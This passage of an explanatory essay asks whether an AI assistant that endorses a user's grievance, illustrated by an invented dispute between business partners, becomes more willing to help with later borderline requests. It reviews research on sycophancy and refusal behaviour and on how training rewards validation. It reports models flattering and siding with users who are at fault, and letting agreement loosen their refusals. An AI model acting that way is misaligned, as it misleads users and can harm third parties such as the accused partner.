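# Does agreeing with a user's grievance make an AI assistant more willing to help later?

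## The question and the comparison that would answer it

A user may tell an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a person or institution treated them wrongly, and the assistant may agree. The user may then ask for something the assistant would normally question. The issue is whether the earlier agreement itself makes the assistant more likely to help. Ordinary conversations are poor evidence on this, because the user's grievance could have led the assistant both to agree and to help.

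In an invented example, a user named Mara tells the assistant that her former business partner emptied their joint account and then told their clients that she was the thief. The assistant agrees that he wronged her. Over the next few messages, she asks for five things, in rising order of potential harm: a letter demanding the money back, a statement to the clients, a message meant to frighten him, his current home address, and a way to get into his email.

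A borderline request is one that an assistant sometimes grants and sometimes questions or refuses. The requests in the middle of the list fit this description. The statement to clients could be a plain denial, or it could call the man a thief by name, which may be defamatory if Mara is lying or mistaken. The frightening message could be a stern warning of legal action or an outright threat. Mara needs the man's address to serve court papers, but she could also use it to turn up at his door at night. The demand letter is not borderline, because it is ordinary correspondence that an assistant will draft for nearly anyone. The email break-in is probably not borderline either, because getting into another person's account without permission is a crime in most countries, however badly the owner has behaved, and assistants routinely refuse to help with it.

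This sorting is based on the content of the requests, and a given model may draw the lines elsewhere. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took requests that a model had refused, repeated each one in four fresh conversations, and called it movable if the model sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. Only 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused requests were movable, depending on the model. Most refusals are therefore firm, at least when nothing comes before the request, so agreement may affect only a narrow band of requests. An experimenter would still keep Mara's first and last requests as checks. A model that drafts the demand letter 99 times in 100 leaves almost no room for a rise, but any increase from zero in help with the email break-in would be more worrying than a shift on the requests in the middle.

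### How a chat model comes to agree and to refuse

A chat model generates each reply from the whole transcript. When Mara sends a new message, the software passes it to the model along with her earlier messages and the model's earlier replies. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells developers the same, and adds that they may write the earlier assistant turns themselves. By the time Mara asks for the address, "he wronged you" is a line of input text under the assistant's label. It can therefore influence the next reply, and an experimenter can change it without changing Mara's messages.

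There is direct evidence that such lines matter. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose slightly, by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shorter transcript might have produced this gain, so in a subset of 264 conversations they padded the replacement to the length of the original reply. The gain hardly differed (0.068 with padding, 0.069 without). The study measured the quality of answers on tasks such as mathematics, code and database queries. It establishes that a model's earlier words can alter its later ones, which Mara's case requires, but it did not test whether agreeing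 with a grievance makes a model more willing to help.

The model's habits come from training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from selected examples of prompts and good replies. The third stage is preference training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly.

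Refusal training runs through the later stages of training. Developers include examples and ratings in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline it, ask about it or offer something safer. The model learns a tendency to respond in these ways, but it draws each reply from a range of possible ones with different probabilities, so it can help with a borderline request once and refuse the same request the next time. We can therefore speak of the chance of help even for a single model and a single transcript.

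Sycophancy is the habit of favouring what the user wants to hear over the assistant's best independent judgement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim, from genuine agreement with a true one. Mara's assistant cannot apply that test because it has heard only her side. If her partner did empty the account, "he wronged you" is correct, but the assistant would have had the same grounds for saying it if she had made up the same story.

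RLHF is the usual explanation for why models agree so readily, on the reasoning that raters like agreement, but it looks like a minor part of the story. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, applies this reasoning to something close to Mara's situation: when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's view. This may well happen, but models seem to become sycophantic mostly before preference training. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 training paths through 741 saved stages, with each path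 leading to a released open model and the models drawn from 10 families. They likewise found that, in most paths, yielding to users came before any of the later stages.

A single broad disposition, wherever in training it came from, could make a model quick both to take Mara's side and to do what she asks. The two behaviors would then occur together even if taking her side didn't cause the model to do what she asks.

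### The licensing effect

The comparison that isolates the agreement keeps Mara's words identical and changes only what the assistant said in between. In one version it gives an acknowledgement, which recognises her feelings without judging who was at fault: "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you're angry." In the other it gives an endorsement, which says she is in the right: "He took your money and then lied about it. You did nothing wrong." (Agreement comes in more grades than these, and an endorsement that slips in a promise to help would spoil the test.) The licensing effect is the difference in what follows:

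licensing effect = P(help | complaint, endorsement, request) − P(help | complaint, acknowledgement, request)

P(help | …) is the chance that the assistant complies, given a transcript with those parts in that order. Complying means giving the substance of what Mara asked for, with or without warnings. This definition does not guarantee a positive result. An assistant that has just told Mara she is in the right might also tell her that sending the threat would put her in the wrong, and decline to write it.

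Suppose an experimenter puts the address request to one model a great many times and gets the figures below. They are invented.

| Conversation | Chance of help | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20% | |
| Complaint and request in one message | 32% | +12 points |
| Complaint, acknowledgement, request | 34% | +2 points |
| Complaint, endorsement, request | 41% | +7 points |

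Comparing only the first and last rows would overstate the effect of agreement, which accounts for 7 of the 21 points between them. The complaint accounts for another 12, which gave the assistant a reason for the request that it did not have before. The remaining 2 come from having an earlier exchange, together with any effect of a sympathetic tone.

The 12 points are also easier to defend than the 7. A complaint is evidence, if weak and one-sided, and an allegation of theft makes it plausible that Mara needs an address to file a lawsuit. The endorsement adds no fact about the partner that she had not already supplied. An assistant that had weighed her story and looked for holes in it could reasonably rely on its verdict later, because the verdict would reflect that careful thought. This defense has little force where the assistant simply took her side.

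A complaint presumably affects the assistant's answer because the assistant trusts the user and takes the theft as given. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reliance in *TrustMI*. They treated an assistant as trusting a user when it acts on a claim it cannot check, and assembled 2,000 conversations, each with two replies that both carry out the request, only one of which depends on the claim. From these pairs they derived an adjustment to a model's internal activity that increased or decreased reliance in all six models they tried, whether they applied it to the user's message or to the reply as the model wrote it. This suggests that an endorsement could raise compliance without any loyalty to Mara. Once the assistant has repeated her allegation as fact, it may treat the allegation as settled when the next request arrives. Trust and something more like commitment could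 each produce the same 7 points, so separating them would take a further experiment.

The comparison needs the acknowledgement row because an earlier exchange can lower compliance as well as raise it. In Jordan's experiment, a single harmless question, asked and answered first, lowered it on all nine models. Suppose any earlier exchange lowered compliance with Mara's request by 15 points. Compliance would then be 17% in the acknowledgement row and 24% in the endorsement row. Compared only with the 32% for a complaint and request sent together, endorsement would seem to make the assistant more cautious, even though the licensing effect would still be 7 points.

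The comparison also needs two smaller controls. Endorsements may run longer than acknowledgements, so the two replies should match in length, as in the padded control of Li and colleagues. The grader of the final reply should not see the earlier ones, because a grader who has just read that Mara was in the right may judge the help more leniently. Jordan used two judge models that saw only the last request and its answer, and counted a reply as compliance only when both agreed.

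The experiment also has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of telling 41% from 34% at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 750 independent conversations of each kind. Running Mara's story 750 times would not provide them, because the repeats share the quirks of one story. Jordan found that precision depended far more on the number of different requests than on the number of repeats, so the experiment needs many grievances and many requests.

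By holding Mara's words fixed, the definition deliberately excludes any effect the assistant's agreement would have on what she writes next. A real Mara, told that she did nothing wrong, might skip the demand letter and go straight to the threat, or stop explaining why she wants the address. Li and colleagues state explicitly that their own estimates, which use the same method, exclude any change in how users would have responded.

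The excluded path may be large. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a personal issue with a chat model and found the effects named in the title. Their non-sycophantic version is a useful template for the comparison above. They instructed it to regard the user's actions as unjustified while staying polite and empathic, so that disagreement did not also mean coldness. But they measured the effect on people. Even if agreeing had no licensing effect on an assistant, it could still lead Mara to ask for worse things.

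### Planted replies and the model's own

To get an endorsement into the transcript, the experimenter can write one and insert it under the assistant's label, which researchers call a planted reply, or let the model answer Mara and keep whatever it says. The two methods answer different questions, so substituting one for the other can cause a lot of confusion.

A planted reply shows what its particular words do. Every model gets the same endorsement and the same acknowledgement, chosen by the experimenter and unrelated to the merits of the complaint, so a difference in later help must come from the reply. The drawback is that the model might never have written that reply. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much this can matter. They asked commercial models for verdicts on short moral stories, added a line from the user, and asked for the verdict again. Replacing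 the model's first answer with another sample of its usual answer changed almost nothing. But when they replaced it with an answer the model gave only occasionally, the model returned to its usual verdict far more often (by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models), almost regardless of what the user's line said.

In Mara's case, some models will seldom declare her ex-partner guilty on her word. If the experimenter inserts "he stole from you" into such a model's transcript, the model may return to its usual caution as soon as she asks for the address. The measured licensing effect would then be near zero because the endorsement was not typical of the model.

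Models may also treat inserted replies differently from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models can tell that they did not write an earlier reply, and that models often revert to their normal answer without remarking on it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a subtler sign of this, that trained chat models continue their own text with more confidence than text from another model. Planted replies may also have too strong an effect. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools in conversation, supplies ideal earlier turns and warns that a model can pick up the pattern from them and score better than it would in real use. Similarly, planting a series of warm, obliging replies may teach the model to be obliging.

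Letting the model write its own reply avoids all this and shows what a user would see in practice. But it brings back the selection problem, because the model will tend to endorse detailed, plausible and sympathetic complaints, which would have received more help anyway. A compromise is to sample, say, fifty replies to the same complaint from the same model, sort them into endorsements and acknowledgements, and continue each one with the same request. This keeps the complaint fixed and the replies in the model's own words. It works only for complaints that get both kinds of reply, and the endorsing replies may differ from the others in other ways, such as how often they offer to help.

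Write e for the share of such complaints that a model endorses in its own replies, and L for the licensing effect. Compared with only acknowledging the complaints, endorsing that share adds e × L to the model's chance of helping later. If L is 7 points, a model that endorses 80% of complaints like Mara's is 5.6 points more likely to help than if it only acknowledged them, and one that endorses 10% is 0.7 points more likely. A planted experiment can estimate L, but e has to be measured from the model's own replies. The calculation assumes that L is the same for planted and natural endorsements, and Huang and Zhang's findings are a reason to check that.

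### What nobody has tested directly

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to keep a user's grievance and later request the same, vary only whether the assistant agreed with the grievance, and count how often it then helps. The closest studies each include part of this design.

Huang and Cai come closest in how they vary the assistant's words. They present a short first-person account, such as one by a person who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and insert a verdict from the assistant that the act was wrong or that it was acceptable. They run every account with both verdicts. The user then offers an opinion, a challenge or a neutral remark, in fixed wording, and the model judges the act again. This manipulation is very nearly the right one, but the outcome is a second verdict rather than willingness to help. A model could keep saying that Mara's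 partner wronged her and still not look up where he lives. A smaller mismatch is that the accounts describe what the user did, while Mara's describes what someone did to her.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, also study opinions, without asking the model to do anything. They take a position on a moral dilemma that the model did not hold and present it as the model's own previous answer, the user's view, or another AI's. Models were more likely to adopt the position when it was presented as their own, although this effect was much weaker in newer models. If endorsing a grievance makes a model more willing to help later because it treats the endorsement as its own position, one would expect to see this kind of effect.

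Jordan measures the relevant outcome, which is compliance with a later request. Every conversation ends with the same request, and Jordan compares compliance when nothing comes before it, when the model has just refused a larger version, when it has answered a harmless question, and when it has refused something unrelated. But the earlier turns are all questions and requests, and the model never takes the user's side in a dispute. The final requests in the main experiment also ask for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, which is very different from asking for a message meant to frighten a particular man.

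Other work changes what the user says. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) adds a few sentences expressing praise, trust, dependency or disappointment to a harmful request, each with a demand for a direct answer. This tests pressure from the user, so it is more comparable to the complaint (12 points in the invented table) than to the agreement (7 points).

The missing experiment would combine the first half of Huang and Cai's design with the second half of Jordan's. Each conversation would contain a grievance, a planted endorsement or acknowledgement of it, and a borderline request in fixed wording, and judges would see only the end of the conversation. The experiment would need to cover several developers' models. In Jordan's study, following a refused large request with a smaller one raised compliance on four of Anthropic's models but lowered it on a fifth and on models from OpenAI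 and Google. A licensing effect found in one assistant would therefore be poor evidence about the one Mara uses.

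## Agreeing with a feeling, a verdict or a plan

An assistant can agree with Mara by acknowledging her feelings ("You sound worn out and angry"), endorsing her side of the dispute ("You did nothing wrong"), or approving a plan ("He deserves a scare, so go ahead and give him one").

An assistant that has approved a plan by telling Mara to scare the man can hardly object when she later asks it to write the frightening message, so planting such a reply would spoil a test of the licensing effect. Endorsing her verdict that the man stole from her doesn't settle whether she should threaten him, since she could be right about the theft and still be wrong to threaten him. Acknowledging her feelings leaves open both whether he stole from her and whether she should threaten him.

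Therapists make a similar distinction. In dialectical behavior therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed, validating a patient's reaction means conveying that it makes sense given the patient's circumstances. The therapist doesn't have to accept the patient's account of events or approve of what the patient did next. A therapist can tell a patient that her rage is understandable and also that sending forty messages overnight made things worse. Linehan also distinguished between a reaction making sense because of a person's history and making sense because the present situation warrants it.

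That second distinction helps with a hard case, "Anyone would be furious." The sentence implies a verdict without stating one, although it looks like an acknowledgement because it is about a feeling. It presents fury as the normal response to what happened, which is true only if events went roughly as Mara describes. If she emptied the account herself, few people in her position would be furious.

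A rough check is whether the assistant could say the same thing to the ex-partner, after hearing his version, without contradicting itself. "You sound worn out and angry" passes, but "You did nothing wrong" fails because one of them took the money. "Anyone would be furious" passes if taken literally, but both would probably think the assistant was on their side. "If he emptied the account, you have every reason to be furious" is nearly as sympathetic and doesn't assume that he did.

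Even a bland reply may come across as agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (final version in *Science*, March 2026) had no neutral condition in its experiments on people, and the researchers report that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If a model treats its own earlier replies the same way, an acknowledgement already carries a little endorsement, and a licensing effect measured against it will come out too small.

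### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark that scores several kinds of agreement separately. They ran it on 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, between March and September 2025. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models validated the user's emotions or perspective in 72% of replies, against 22% for human advisers. They accepted the user's framing of the situation without challenge in 88%, against 60% for humans. (The benchmark's "validation" is a little broader than acknowledgement, because it includes lines such as "You're right to feel this way".)

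Cheng and colleagues tested whether models have high rates like these because they hold more lenient standards than people do. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the poster in every case, and GPT-4o rewrote each post as the other party might tell it. A model with any consistent standard, lenient or strict, should clear one narrator and blame the other. When asked for a one-word verdict on each version, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average.

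| Model | Clears both narrators | Validates both | Accepts both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Average of all 11 | 48% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-5 seldom cleared both narrators of blame, but it accepted both framings four times out of five. A model like this might never tell Mara that she is in the right, yet still refer to "the money he took" as an established fact. If the licensing effect works by turning her allegation into a premise, accepting her framing could matter more than giving an explicit verdict, and an experimenter who searches the replies for "you did nothing wrong" would miss it.

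The 48% figure is probably too high. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short audit of the benchmark, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. A rewrite that drops the narrator's worst act may describe someone who isn't at fault, so a model that clears both sides could be right about the text it was given. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate was still substantial.

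The *Science* study also measured how often the same 11 models approved of what the user did or proposed to do, counting only replies that took a clear stance. On 2,000 posts where Reddit had judged the poster to be at fault, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected the posts for that verdict. Reddit's voters have their own norms, but the result held up when the researchers used judgments from paid crowdworkers instead.

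In the abstract, the researchers write that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points more often. On the advice questions, 39.1% of the human replies that took a stance approved of the user's action, and a rate 49% higher than that would be 58%. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it.

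But those percentages leave out most of the replies. Annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, so the researchers counted only explicit stances. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions, and 69% of the human ones. As a share of all replies, explicit approval is 39% for GPT-5, 19% for GPT-4o and 12% for humans. Two of the smaller models explicitly approve about as rarely as people do. These lower figures are a better guide to e, the share of complaints that a model endorses in its own words, although e would need to be measured separately for grievances like Mara's. Using 87% for e would greatly exaggerate how often there is an endorsement that could affect later help.

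Approval of plans is harder to find in this research because the measure combines what users have done with what they intend to do. The closest material is a set of 6,560 advice-forum statements that mention lying, forging a signature, secret surveillance and other harmful acts. On average, the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a clear stance. DeepSeek-V3 approved in 71%, GPT-4o in 67%, Claude in 29% and Qwen in 22%. Fifty of the statements concern petty revenge, including one that could be Mara's: "I should make him pay for all the trouble he caused me."

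A model may flatter a person more readily than it approves a bad plan. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored eight Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.27 when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, and 1.72 when users proposed something unethical. The evidence is thin, because a Gemini model did the scoring and the five people who checked it were the author, three relatives and one other person. But it is consistent with the other evidence that a high rate of one kind of agreement is a poor guide to the rate of another.

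Most of these models are now more than a year old, but the tendency does not seem to have disappeared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. Developers report improvement on their own measures. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, down from 1.77 for Opus 5. But that audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could do well on it and still side with nearly everyone who complains about an ex-partner.

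Mara would also be using an app, while researchers usually send their prompts through a developer interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) ran the ELEPHANT posts through both and reports a difference, which is a reason to repeat any test of the licensing effect in the product people actually use.

### How the telling changes the verdict

A user who insists that she is in the right can make an assistant more likely to blame her. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, changed one feature of each at a time, and collected 129,156 verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Adding a self-justifying line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage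 points.

In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a flat statement that he wasn't, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". The edit removed a sign of doubt and added a defense, so either could have changed the verdicts.

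The most effective edit meant to help the narrator was a claim that the other person had "done this kind of thing before". So a further allegation about her ex-partner would probably help Mara more than declaring her innocence. That might be justified, since a history of theft, if true, is relevant to whether he stole this time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that some of these shifts may be reasonable responses to new information.

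Changing a post's point of view adds no information, but retelling it in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Asking the same model again about the same text changed about 8%. Verdicts were much steadier when a model had originally blamed only the other party, as one would expect it to do with Mara's story. Only 8.9% of those verdicts changed across all the edits.

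How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered more than any of this. On a sample balanced across types of verdict, models that had to choose a label blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time. When they received only the story and could reply freely, the figure fell to 9.2%. Part of the drop came from replies that gave no verdict, which made up 21% of the free-form answers to the unedited posts. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

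People bring their grievances to chatbots in this free-form way, so the rates of 51% and 48% above, which come from one-word verdicts, are unlikely to match what users see. In open conversation, a model is much less likely to tell Mara that she is in the wrong, but it may acknowledge her distress and move on to what she could do next without saying that she is in the right.

### What an endorsement does to the person who hears it

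The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post about behavior that readers had condemned, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of that behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

The researchers kept the tone polite and empathic in both versions and told the chatbot not to suggest any action or message unless the participant asked about one. The versions therefore differed mainly in their verdict.

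The verdict alone changed what people intended to do. People who heard they were in the right rated their own conduct about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale than those who heard they were in the wrong. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in the two imagined cases, at 1.5 to 2 points for how people rated their conduct and 1 to 1.5 points for their willingness to make amends. Using a warmer, more human style or telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference to either outcome.

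Participants in the imagined cases also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% of messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. This is evidence that an endorsement can change what Mara asks for, a path that the licensing effect leaves out.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of each gap comes from hearing "you were right" and how much from hearing "you were wrong". The effect of an acknowledgement might fall anywhere between the two. The conflicts were also mild, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list, and the researchers avoided clear-cut wrongs such as theft. Someone who has lost her savings may already be so sure of her case that an endorsement adds little.

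People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the same source of advice. If developers train models on such reactions, they will tend to reward endorsement.

### Why training produces endorsement

Ratings of individual replies seem to favor validation only slightly. Cheng and colleagues checked datasets in which people or models had chosen the better of two replies. In three collections of advice conversations, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, against 33% of the rejected ones. In a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, the figures were 5% and 4%. These differences are statistically significant but small, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training.

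Training on how users react over a whole conversation can push a chatbot harder towards agreement. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this with RLVER, a published method for making chatbots more empathetic. A language model plays the user, following one of 500 character profiles, and reports the character's feelings throughout the conversation. The chatbot's reward is the simulated user's final emotional score. The chatbot has four conversations with each simulated user, and training makes it more likely to respond as it did in the higher-scoring ones.

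Each profile includes a private goal that the chatbot never sees. Some of the simulated users want to reflect on a problem or analyse it, but 24.6% want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot could learn to please these users either by working out who they are and endorsing only them, or by endorsing everybody more readily.

Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on populations in which 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of users wanted validation. They then gave each copy 1,000 Reddit posts. Readers had found the poster at fault in half of them. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it said that the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. This definition separates the verdict from the tone. Of 52 warm replies that pointed out a fault, the automated judges counted only 7 as endorsements.

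The copies learned to endorse everyone more readily. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.1 points according to one judge model and 4.4 points according to another. Copies trained without any validation-seekers stayed close to the original model's 34%. Most of the effect remained when the emotional score was replaced with ratings of whole conversations by a judge model that was not given the users' goals, perhaps because the conversations still included the users' reactions.

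A simplified calculation shows how a minority can have this influence. Suppose that endorsing a user, rather than challenging them, gains G points of reward from someone who wants validation and loses C points from anyone else. If s is the share of validation-seekers, endorsing everybody pays on average when

s × G > (1 − s) × C

At RLVER's share of 24.6%, this holds if G is a little more than three times C. In the training runs, the loss may rarely have shown up, because the chatbot seldom challenged anyone and there were few challenges for the reward to favour. It was also hard to tell users apart. Guesses at a user's goal from the opening message had a balanced accuracy of 63%, where chance is 50%.

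Users could not avoid the effect by asking for candour. When the researchers added a line to the posts asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong, endorsement of at-fault posters still rose by 11 points across the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, compared with 13 points without the line. In the median run among those chosen for the main test, the increase for people who asked for honesty was about 77% of the increase for people who asked for reassurance. The request had barely affected the original model, so training mostly failed to add a safeguard rather than removing one that already worked.

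When the chatbot could see each user's goal during training, it instead learned to treat users differently. At least 96% of the time, it endorsed posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. The spillover to people who asked for honesty was only about 3 points. So if Mara told such a model that she just wanted someone on her side, it would almost certainly endorse her, and the endorsement would be useless as a judgment on what her partner did.

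Standard tests did not detect the change. ELEPHANT's validation score did not rise on the same replies, because it also counts warm replies that tell the poster they were at fault. A developer who tracked only that score would have missed that the model was giving more favourable verdicts.

These results come from one small model and simulated users. Real people may reward endorsement more or less than a language model playing them does, and larger models may be better at inferring what a user wants. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose by 18 to 22 points among people who asked for honesty, but it also rose by 6 points in one run with no validation-seekers. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six publicly released empathetic models that the researchers could test endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. Kardia-R1 endorsed them 64% of the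 time, compared with 30% for its original. But these models differ from their originals in many other ways, and only one of the two for which the researchers had predicted a rise clearly showed it.

### The signal-detection analysis

If a model sides with more people who are at fault, it may have become worse at judging who is at fault, or it may judge this as well as before but side with people on weaker evidence. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these two possibilities.

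We can treat the model as scoring each post for how blameless the poster seems, and endorsing the poster when the score exceeds a threshold. Posters who are not at fault score higher on average than those who are, but the two groups' scores overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the model discriminates between the groups. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A lower c means that the model endorses posters more readily.

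Let H be the rate of endorsement for posters who are not at fault and F the rate for those who are, and let z turn a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The original Qwen model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. Since z(0.61) is about 0.28 and z(0.34) is about −0.41, d′ is about 0.69 and c is about 0.07. The model therefore had a modest ability to tell the two groups apart and little bias for or against endorsing posters.

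Zhang and colleagues estimate that raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowers c by 0.46. With d′ fixed, c falls to about −0.39. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c ≈ 0.74 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c ≈ 0.05, which correspond to endorsement rates of 77% and 52%.

| | Original model | Bar lowered by 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses posters not at fault | 61% | 77% |
| Endorses posters at fault | 34% | 52% |
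| Discrimination, d′ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Criterion, c | 0.07 | −0.39 |

In the experiment, d′ rose slightly, by about 0.12 for the same change in share, which would put the two rates nearer 79% and 50%. The model distinguished the groups at least as well as before, but it now cleared about half of the people who were at fault. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should adjust the bar, for example by adding simulated users who reward being challenged, rather than teach the model to judge fault better, because the training had not harmed that ability.

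Lowering the bar also makes an endorsement weaker evidence that the person is not at fault. Suppose that half of all complainants are at fault. An endorsement from the original model raises the chance that the person is not at fault from 50% to 64% (0.61 divided by the sum of 0.61 and 0.34). With the lower bar, it raises that chance only to 60%. A refusal to endorse becomes stronger evidence of fault, raising the chance that the person is at fault to 68%, compared with 63% before.

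A more capable model would presumably be better at telling who was in the wrong. But if Mara's assistant performed at this level and treated its own "you did nothing wrong" as a reason to find the man's address, it would be relying on a verdict that had moved the odds that she did nothing wrong from even to about three to two.

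## Whether granting the complaint commits the assistant to helping

Suppose the assistant is right and Mara's partner did steal from her. It is a further question whether the assistant should therefore help with what she asks next. A licensing effect would be a fact about how assistants behave, and they could behave that way without good reason. An argument to justify it might go like this:

1. Mara's partner wronged her.
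2. A person who has suffered a wrong may seek redress, meaning something that repairs the wrong or makes up for it.
3. What Mara asks for is redress.
4. An assistant may help someone seek redress by permissible means.
5. So the assistant should help Mara.

Endorsing the complaint supports only premise 1. Premises 2 and 4 are hard to deny as general principles. The argument moves from "may" to "should" at the end, but this matters little for an assistant, whose job is to help unless there is a reason not to. The bigger problem is that "redress" could include arson as well as lawsuits, and premise 2 is true only of permissible redress. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that the request is a permissible form of redress, and whether it is varies a lot across Mara's five requests.

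### Testing the argument on the five requests

The argument works for the demand letter, because asking for the money back is a direct way to repair a theft, the demand matches the loss, and the partner can dispute it. But the assistant hardly needs the argument here. A mistaken demand usually does little damage, so the assistant would draft the letter even for someone whose story it doubted.

Clients are third parties who will use the statement to decide whom to trust with their business. Mara knows whether she took the money, and a denial is a fitting answer to a false accusation. Calling her partner a thief is riskier because it could harm a man who had no chance to reply.

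The main issue with the frightening message is proportion. A warning that Mara will sue gives her partner a reason to pay, and she is entitled to carry it out. A threat to hurt him might also get the money back, but a debt doesn't entitle her to use violence, so it doesn't entitle her to threaten it either. If she only wants him to be afraid, the message is a punishment that doesn't repair anything.

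Mara could use the address to seek redress or revenge, so premise 3 depends on her intent, which the assistant cannot see. A lawyer or professional process server could often find him and deliver court papers without giving her the address. Refusing would therefore hinder an honest user less than it first appears.

Mara would not be justified in breaking into her partner's email, even if she only wants proof of the theft. A court can order him to hand over records after hearing his objections, and his inbox also contains messages from people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

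Due process matters here because both sides of a dispute can feel wronged, and Cheng and colleagues showed with paired Reddit posts that both can find an assistant that agrees with them. An assistant that treated its own agreement as enough reason to help would sometimes help each side threaten the other.

### What agreeing obliges a speaker to do

Mara might object that the assistant has already taken her side and cannot back out now. Philosophers of argument have studied this kind of complaint. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin modelled a conversation as a game in which each participant has a commitment store, a running record of the claims they have made or accepted. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains that we infer commitments in this sense from what people say and do, and that they differ from private beliefs. We can therefore easily apply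 the idea to a chat model without deciding whether it believes that the man is a thief, because the transcript shows that it accepted the claim.

How much granting a complaint obliges the assistant to do depends on how it accepted the claim. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use in an argument. In one of his examples, Peter argues that the good skating weather will last and gets Olga to agree that the almanac is right. Peter can then use this in his argument, but he can't demand that Olga prove it, because she may have taken it on trust.

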